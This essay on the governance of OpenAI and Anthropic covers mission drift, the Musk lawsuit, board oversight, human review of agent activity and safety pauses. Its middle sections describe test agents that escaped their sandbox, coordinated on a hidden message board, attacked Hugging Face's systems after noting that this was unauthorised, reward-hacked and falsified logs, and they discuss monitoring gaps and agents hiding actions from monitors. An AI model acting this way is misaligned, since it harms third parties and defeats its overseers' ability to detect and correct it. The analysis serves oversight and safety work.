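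The site concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the second director who serves only the nonprofit, joined about six weeks before the deadline. The site also lists contracts with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold stakes. For example, about two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares.

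The site accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and then dismantling its safety teams. OpenAI dissolved four such teams in about two years, including Superalignment and, in 2026, a team that prepared for severe risks.

The site's strongest points are the board overlap and the contracts, because a director who profits from a supplier has a reason to favour it even when that conflicts with the mission. The case on safety is weaker, because it relies partly on the wording of the tax form, and a company can dissolve a team without ending its work. Still, four team closures in two years are hard to explain as routine reorganisation, especially when the first team had not finished its four-year programme.

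When an earlier coalition asked Bonta to stop the restructuring, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit. Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI* quotes the company as saying, "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work." In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from four outside organisations would work inside the company and evaluate its models and safeguards. OpenAI gives up some secrecy by letting them in, which is evidence against drift, but the evidence would be stronger if the announcement had not followed a public scandal about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems.

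A sign of pressure in the other direction appeared a few weeks later. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Brockman had told staff to favour projects that would bring in revenue soon over those that would attract more users. He wrote that most projects should aim for results within about six months, because OpenAI was going to be a public company and its figures would face more scrutiny. On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's quarterly revenue was about 20 per cent below its internal target.

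The memo did not break any commitment, and attracting users is also a commercial goal. But safety research often takes years, and if the six-month rule applies to it, the memo could change what OpenAI works on more than any edit to its mission statement would.

### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk's lawsuit was the best chance so far for a court to rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, which he said was for a charity. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He asked the court to remove both men from OpenAI's leadership, undo the restructuring and order a payment that press reports put at between $130 billion and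 $150 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. They argued that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company, tried to gain control of it and left when he failed (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). They also said that the mission had not changed and that a nonprofit board still ran OpenAI.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California law allows three years to bring a charitable trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk had testified that he believed Altman's reassurances until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. The jury took less than two hours to conclude that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he was suing over. Its verdict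 was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims.

Musk's claims were filed too late, so the jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the mission. Musk was right to complain that nobody had ruled on the merits. He told his followers he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact rather than law.

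The verdict is some evidence of how open OpenAI was. If Musk knew about the for-profit plans by 2021, OpenAI can't have hidden them from him until 2023. That helps the company on the third question of the drift test, at least for the years when it built the capped-profit business. It doesn't help on the other three questions, and what Musk knew in 2021 has no bearing on the end of the cap in 2025.

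Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, also testified at the trial. They saw no problem with the for-profit entity and pointed to the roughly $200 billion of value it had created for the nonprofit. That is a good answer to the charge that somebody stole the charity's assets, but it doesn't address the charge of drift, because a charity can become very rich while the business it owns pursues goals other than the charity's mission.

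### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made fewer promises that outsiders can check. Its 2021 incorporation document committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions, up to 2024, refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording doesn't obviously benefit investors and, if anything, means directors should look further ahead.

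Critics more often accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise not to advance the AI frontier. In 2023, the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. By 2026, it was selling some of the world's most capable models. thezvi interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is now recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

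That is close to a reversal, but Anthropic had stated a wish, and its legal purpose contains no promise to stay behind its competitors. Under the test, this is a change of strategy rather than drift, because no binding commitment became weaker. People who joined or supported the company because of its early caution may still reasonably feel misled. In 2026, Anthropic did loosen a firmer commitment, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That change mainly concerns the pace set by rivals.

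Anthropic's choice of investors raises a similar issue. Amazon and Google own large stakes, and Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion for computing power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Anthropic owes Microsoft another $44.9 billion. Its stated purpose didn't rule out such investors, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so taking their money broke no commitment.

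### A mission kept at a cost

The best evidence against drift at Anthropic is its dispute with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. In early 2026, the department wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with both the department and defence contractors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

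Here a customer openly asked for fewer safeguards and had the power to punish a refusal. Anthropic could not have known it would win in court, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lévesque's claim that these companies resolve any tension in favour of money does not fit this case.

It is less certain how much the refusal proves. Anthropic was growing so fast that it could afford to lose even a large customer, and refusing probably helped its reputation with staff and some customers. The dispute was also about how a customer could use an existing model, so it does not show whether Anthropic would hold back a new model that every customer wanted.

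### What Anthropic's founders told investors

In Anthropic's prospectus, the founders mostly present mission and profit as mutually reinforcing. newmoney (2026), a Greek business site, reports that they describe the mission as the single goal behind all their efforts and as a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff. They also list drift as a business risk, warning that competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff or very rapid growth could pull Anthropic away from its mission and damage the culture it credits for its success.

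The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in 318 pages, alongside a warning that Anthropic "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose. The article compares the term with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Despite that motto, Google twice settled government charges over users' privacy within about eight years of its listing. The comparison is a fair warning about mottos, but Anthropic, unlike Google, has given independent trustees the right to elect most of its board.

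The founders also passed on advice about their valuation: "Never let your company be worth a dollar more than it is actually worth," as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). A company with an inflated share price has to keep disappointing people or take risks to justify it, so the advice makes sense for a business that may one day want to slow down. But the founders do not tell investors how much profit they would give up for the mission, or in what circumstances, so a future board could call almost any balance between profit and mission consistent with what Anthropic promised.

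### The changes compared

The table applies the test to the main cases. OpenAI does worse than Anthropic, partly because it made more specific commitments that it could break.

| Change | Date | Who benefits | Stated reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops safety and freedom from financial return from the mission on its tax form | Form for 2024, public in November 2025 | Investors, if anyone | New words for the same goal | Not drift by itself, since the wording was not binding |
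| OpenAI ends the team to which it had promised a fifth of its secured computing power | May 2024 | Product teams, and investors indirectly | Safety work would continue across the company | Probable drift; only OpenAI has the figures to settle it |
| OpenAI removes the cap on returns | October 2025 | Investors and employees, most of all if OpenAI is extremely successful | Capped returns could not raise enough capital | Partial drift; the nonprofit received a large stake in exchange |
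| Anthropic moves from caution about the frontier to competing for the lead | 2023 to 2026 | Investors and customers | It would otherwise lose to its rivals | Change of strategy; no binding commitment weakened |
| Anthropic takes large investments from its computing suppliers | By 2026 | Amazon and Google | The cost of computing power | Not drift, but a source of commercial pressure |
| Anthropic refuses the Department of Defense's terms | 2026 | People whom surveillance or autonomous weapons might harm | Some uses of Claude are unacceptable | Mission kept at a cost |

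## How far does control lag behind capability, and how much of that can a board see?

A company could keep every promise in its charter and still lose control of a system it had built. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who separate technical from institutional control, say that control exists only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the consequences in time to change the outcome. Somebody must also answer for failing to act. By this demanding standard, people who can only warn, audit or publish a report don't have control.

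Directors can do little about the technical side of control, such as a flaw in a monitoring program. They have much more influence over the institutional side, which includes who receives an alarm, whether that person understands it, and what that person is allowed to do about it.

### Why competence is enough

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that can take actions by itself, such as running programs. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of the usual safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do without them.

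According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck kept going and looked for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident, 93 per cent were among those 198. OpenAI trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

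A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the break-in told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also found no malicious intent. An ordinary program stops with an error message when it can't finish its task, but a skilled and persistent agent tries something else. If that involves another company's servers, only the barriers in between can stop it. The danger grows with the agent's ability unless the barriers improve as well, even when its goal is as trivial as a test score. The attack gained the agents nothing. Many had already worked out the answers but expected the scoring program to check how they had done so, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

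Although the agents acted without malice, some noted in their written reasoning that attacking a real company was probably unauthorised, and then continued. One waited until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part.

Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but people rely on the same records to supervise them. An agent can hide something from its supervisors without being hostile, if doing so helps with the task.

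### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used a shared message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on the board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but a single agent was enough to start the board, and more than 50 had found it within a few hours.

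Agents in training runs had already built such a board in May, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to realise what was happening. The dates in the table come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
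| 27 June | Responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff | They advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal software service | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
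| 19 July | Agents were active in OpenAI's own systems | Security staff | They stopped the active tests and investigated |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after its break-in | Responders at both companies | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | The public | It said it was briefing the board's safety committee |

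The clearest failure of institutional control happened on 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and people traced it to the right test and noticed the message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI has not explained why they thought that was safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

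Eight days later, the leaders responsible for handling the outage still didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had noticed it twice. They treated the takeover as a security flaw, closed the route the agents had used and restarted the tests. But the agents still tended to look for such routes, and they were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI has since acknowledged that this sort of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incident. A security team can fix a flaw without investigating why a model went looking for one, and possibly no one else is responsible for finding out.

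The agents also worked much faster than the people supervising them. They set up the new board on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. OpenAI took 12 days from 8 July to discover its connection with the attack. The alarm on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI that was unrelated to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned about the attack from Hugging Face, whose own investigation had found traces of OpenAI.

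The public record first mentions directors on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said in an announcement that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on new restrictions and their effects. In an updated version, OpenAI (2026) described its review of the incident as taking place "with oversight from" the committee. At least some directors therefore knew by 21 July, one day after OpenAI made the connection and eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. Neither version dates the first briefing, and OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions regular reports to executives but none to directors. The committee is unlikely to have heard of the message board before 19 July, since the leaders closest to the problem hadn't.

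Nobody independent has checked this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the period began on 26 June, but almost everything they examined dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, and we have only OpenAI's word for what its people knew. The investigators' findings about the agents are fairly solid, because they could read the message board and about 1,300 records of what agents did and reasoned. However, there was so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. They also admitted that, when drafting the report and agreeing redactions, they kept in mind that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

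The incident also drew the attention of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly. The panel's preliminary report, written by forty experts in July, warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, according to Rudaw. The first of the shorter briefs that the United Nations had planned to follow it, on 21 September, was about the Hugging Face attack. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident does not assure that people can keep control of more capable systems.

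OpenAI noticed the agents only after they had finished with Hugging Face, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI could control even the models involved. It doesn't prove that OpenAI will fail to control later models, because the company can learn from its mistakes.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The search covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic identified three incidents and later added a fourth. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment provided by another company and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's working systems.

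Neither account suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew of these intrusions before the search. The evidence was in the company's files, but there were only four cases in 141,000. If each incident occupied a single transcript, a person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one. Only a search of every transcript was likely to find them, and a competitor's accident prompted Anthropic to begin one.

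Neither account says when Anthropic's directors, or the trustees who elect most of them, heard about the intrusions. A rule requiring staff to report serious incidents to the board would have helped at OpenAI, where some staff had the information but it didn't reach the people above them, but it would have done nothing at Anthropic, because managers couldn't report what they hadn't noticed. A director there would have had to ask whether anyone was searching the records.

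Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found. Other developers, including Google and Meta, have had similar trouble, according to press reports. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

### How much of the agents' work do people check?

AI agents also do much of the daily work of building new AI models. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues examine how far companies have handed this work to agents. They work at Apollo Research, which has tested monitoring systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the important decisions, and they worry most about companies handing over all three. An agent with a hidden flaw could then help train and test its successor,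 pass the flaw on and make it harder to find.

As agents speed up most of a project, the steps that still need a person account for more of the delay. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Managers who want to keep up with rivals therefore have a reason to remove some of the steps that require human input.

The most quoted figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* come from the companies themselves, and they vary in how much they can support.

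Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to the company's November 2026 announcement of new models. The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a different Anthropic publication for the figure, and nobody outside the company appears to have verified it. It is also a poor measure of control, because it leaves out who decided what to write and who checked the result. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such measures count quantity.

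The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. This definition doesn't support the interpretation in Pistillo and colleagues' summary, which takes the rise to mean that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and release decisions to agents. Later in their paper, they acknowledge that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handoff and that people still make the consequential choices.

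**Human review.** The summary also puts the share of agent activity that people review at less than 0.01 per cent. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues derive a range of 0.001 to 0.01 per cent from an account the company gave in March 2026, before the Hugging Face incident led it to expand its monitoring. Their figure for Anthropic is an estimate, because the company doesn't publish its total number of transcripts. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. People read about 50 a week, at most 0.0001 per cent of the total.

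The Anthropic estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. It also counts only dedicated safety reviews, so it leaves out engineers who check an agent's code before using it. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, people would still be reviewing only about one transcript in 10,000.

A tiny share isn't necessarily a problem, since automatic monitors can search everything and pass the worst cases to a person. The important figure is how many dangerous cases get past both. Anthropic has not extensively tested the later steps, in which software summarises the flagged cases and people read them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting harmful changes on purpose and counting how many slip through, much as US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.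 Without such a count, a board told that monitoring covers nearly all activity doesn't know whether it works.

Reviewers could also fall behind in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 cases that needed human review, clearing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years. A company would surely add reviewers or work faster, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

### Can directors judge such matters?

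Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, is probably one of the few directors who could have read the agents' records and recognised the danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three.

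He reasons that AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research, and could then improve themselves very quickly. He adds that companies train agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He sees recent incidents as evidence that this danger is more than theoretical. His figures imply that the risk rises over time, because a steady 4 per cent a year would add up to only about 11.5 per cent over three years. He calls the figures subjective beliefs and doesn't claim a model behind them, so they are better evidence of how worried one well-informed director is than of the true risk.

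More important for the board's work, he doesn't think AI companies, including OpenAI, are on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He serves on the Safety and Security Committee, where he hopes to provide expertise. Executives who want to reassure the committee now have to persuade a member who can judge their evidence himself.

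The main argument for technical directors is that they know what to ask about a company's safety claims. OpenAI says, for example, that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A director with no technical background might find that reassuring, but an expert would ask whether OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident. OpenAI did use hindsight to improve the monitors it used to search its records, so detecting the same incident may be weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

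There are also good arguments against relying on an AI researcher as a director. Tallarita wants directors with some "cognitive distance" from the people who build AI, and a researcher from the same field may share their assumptions. Other directors may defer to the only expert on the board, leaving it to rely on one person's judgment. Expertise doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which experts made research decisions with AI agents that had secret instructions to favour one option. The experts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues give no comparison with people who had no such agent, so the size of the effect is unclear, but directors could face the same problem when they approve proposals that staff prepared with AI.

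Expertise also has little value without information. OpenAI's board in 2023 included the company's chief scientist and a researcher on AI policy, but Toner still learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Any competent director could have asked the important questions about June 2026 without much technical knowledge: who was allowed to stop a test, how many alarms there had been that month, and whether anyone had ever stopped a test because of an alarm.

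On balance, a board that oversees frontier AI needs at least one or two directors who can examine technical evidence for themselves, and probably several who can't but are willing to ask simple questions repeatedly. OpenAI had plenty of experts on staff that summer, and they noticed the behaviour early, but a more expert board would have done better only if somebody had told it about the behaviour.

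### Is the gap manageable?

OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they found their incidents, dealt with them and told the public. OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it, invited outside investigators, and paused some training while it improved its controls. The attack did not affect OpenAI customers' data, and Hugging Face lost only a limited amount of private data. The agents were also running without the protections OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could make its models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. On this view, the company left off safeguards it should have had on, and engineers can fix that.

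Much of this is persuasive. The hundredfold improvement suggests that known methods can do a lot when a company applies them, but it might not be enough with so many agents at work. As a very rough illustration, cutting the 700 agents that joined the attack by a factor of 100 would still leave seven, and a single agent started the message board.

The companies' claim to have found and contained the incidents is weaker. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and many of the agents had already ended their runs on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. The public also knows only about incidents that companies have discovered and chosen to disclose.

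Defenders could also cite low ratings for misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues unintended goals, in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. But those ratings are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. System cards are also written for models that a company releases. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so directors who relied on system cards would have learned nothing about it.

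OpenAI has also tried to repair the institutional side of control. In August it announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In an incident that OpenAI reported in September, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours, though the 30-minute rule may not have covered that alert.

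## Can one board slow the pace of development?

If control lags behind capability, the obvious remedy is to build the next AI model more slowly. But a board can slow only its own company, so its decision depends partly on what it expects rivals to do. A simple model of two developers shows when trust between them would be enough for both to slow down, and when someone would have to force them to.

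### Two developers and a choice

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The scores below cover everything a developer cares about, including sales, influence and the risk of a disaster. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

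If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will slow.

Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the faster developer runs a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt it too, or because governments and customers would punish it. A then prefers to slow if B slows, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes. Both developers may race because each expects the other to, or both may slow because each trusts the other to.

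Let p be the probability that B slows. A's average payoff is 3p if it slows and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Slowing is therefore better for A if it trusts B enough to put p above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives A an average of 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p, so racing is better however much A trusts B.

Developers in an assurance game therefore need only credible evidence that their rivals will also slow down, while developers in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for racing. With these payoffs, racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so any penalty above 1 would be enough, but somebody must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty.

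Repeated dealings can take the place of a regulator. Suppose A slows until B races, then races forever. B can race and get 4 once and 1 in every later round, or slow and get 3 in every round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, B does better by slowing when 3/(1 − δ) > 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ > 1/3. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and neither expects to win a lead so large that there are no later rounds. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead easier to imagine.

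The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is only about 41 per cent. In the assurance game, that is too low to justify slowing if a single racing rival would remove the benefit.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must add as its models reach given levels of capability and risk. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. No developer in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep that promise. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause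 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old promise could have left Anthropic with the payoff of 0 in the table while less careful companies led the frontier. But the new condition is hard to meet in a close race. If every developer adopted it and none had a significant lead, none would pause. A promise to pause if the others did would suit an assurance game better, because it would give each rival a reason to join.

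Anthropic's ability to withdraw the old promise also shows how little anyone could have relied on it. The new policy puts more weight on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, which inform outsiders but don't stop any work. This meets the test for at least partial mission drift, because Anthropic weakened a precise public commitment without replacing it with an equally strong one, and investors benefited.

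Anthropic's chief executive has since promised more broadly that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hadn't explained why he thought Anthropic would recognise that point and then stop. Because the new promise has no stated trigger, rivals can rely on it even less than on the one Anthropic dropped.

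### The pauses of 2026

Both companies still slowed parts of their work that year without waiting for anyone else. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety. Axios reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

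OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

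Anthropic's longest delay came on 30 November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

| Measure | What stopped | How long | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for deployment, and a larger planned run | Two weeks; the larger run waited until 28 August | No figure |
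| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A "competitive cost", without a figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | No new date in the reports | No figure |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Six weeks' delay and more than 100 staff moved to safety work |

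None of these accounts says that a board or a safety committee made the decision. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, and OpenAI issued its statements on behalf of the company as a whole. Directors may well have approved the pauses in private, and OpenAI had been briefing its Safety and Security Committee since at least July. But the pauses show only that a company can slow itself down, not that a board can make a reluctant management do so.

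A company's own rules may also require some pauses. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well if the model reaches "Critical" capability. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If the safeguards around such a model turn out to be faulty, continuing to develop it would break a published rule, so a pause would keep the company within its rules even if it also helped rivals.

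### What the pauses cost, and whether anyone followed

The simple model predicts that a developer which slows alone will get the worst result. That didn't obviously happen to either company, probably because slowing down is a matter of degree. OpenAI lost 11 days, and it spent them on repairs it needed anyway. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and that the agents found flaws, including one in the widely used compression tool Brotli. Continuing with those flaws in place would also have had drawbacks.

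The repairs may not be complete. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several more weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's pause did not slow any other company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model the day before it ended. Companies plan launches well in advance, so the timing doesn't prove that either took advantage of the pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so a rival that had slowed down to match it could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

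Anthropic's six-week delay was bigger, but according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited the internal use of one model while it ran tests.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year in which all work stopped for six weeks would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

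Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day the delay was announced, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays a Reuters report. One day's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence, but it counts against the expectation that any delay for safety will lower the share price. Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or they may have liked the prospect of rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

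Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after it became a listed company. In thezvi's reading, its prospectus committed it to outside evaluators but not to slowing down alone. The delay is compatible with the prospectus, despite appearing to contradict it, if a single delay is a precaution and slowing down means a lasting limit on the rate of progress. The timing also fits the February policy, since thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best models available that autumn. A delay when Anthropic was behind would be much stronger evidence that it puts safety before its competitive position.

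### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei had called for a general slowdown in September, two and a half months before the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI was speeding up AI development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

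Earlier proposals to pause had raised the question of what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them could have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can investigate. He thought even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research.

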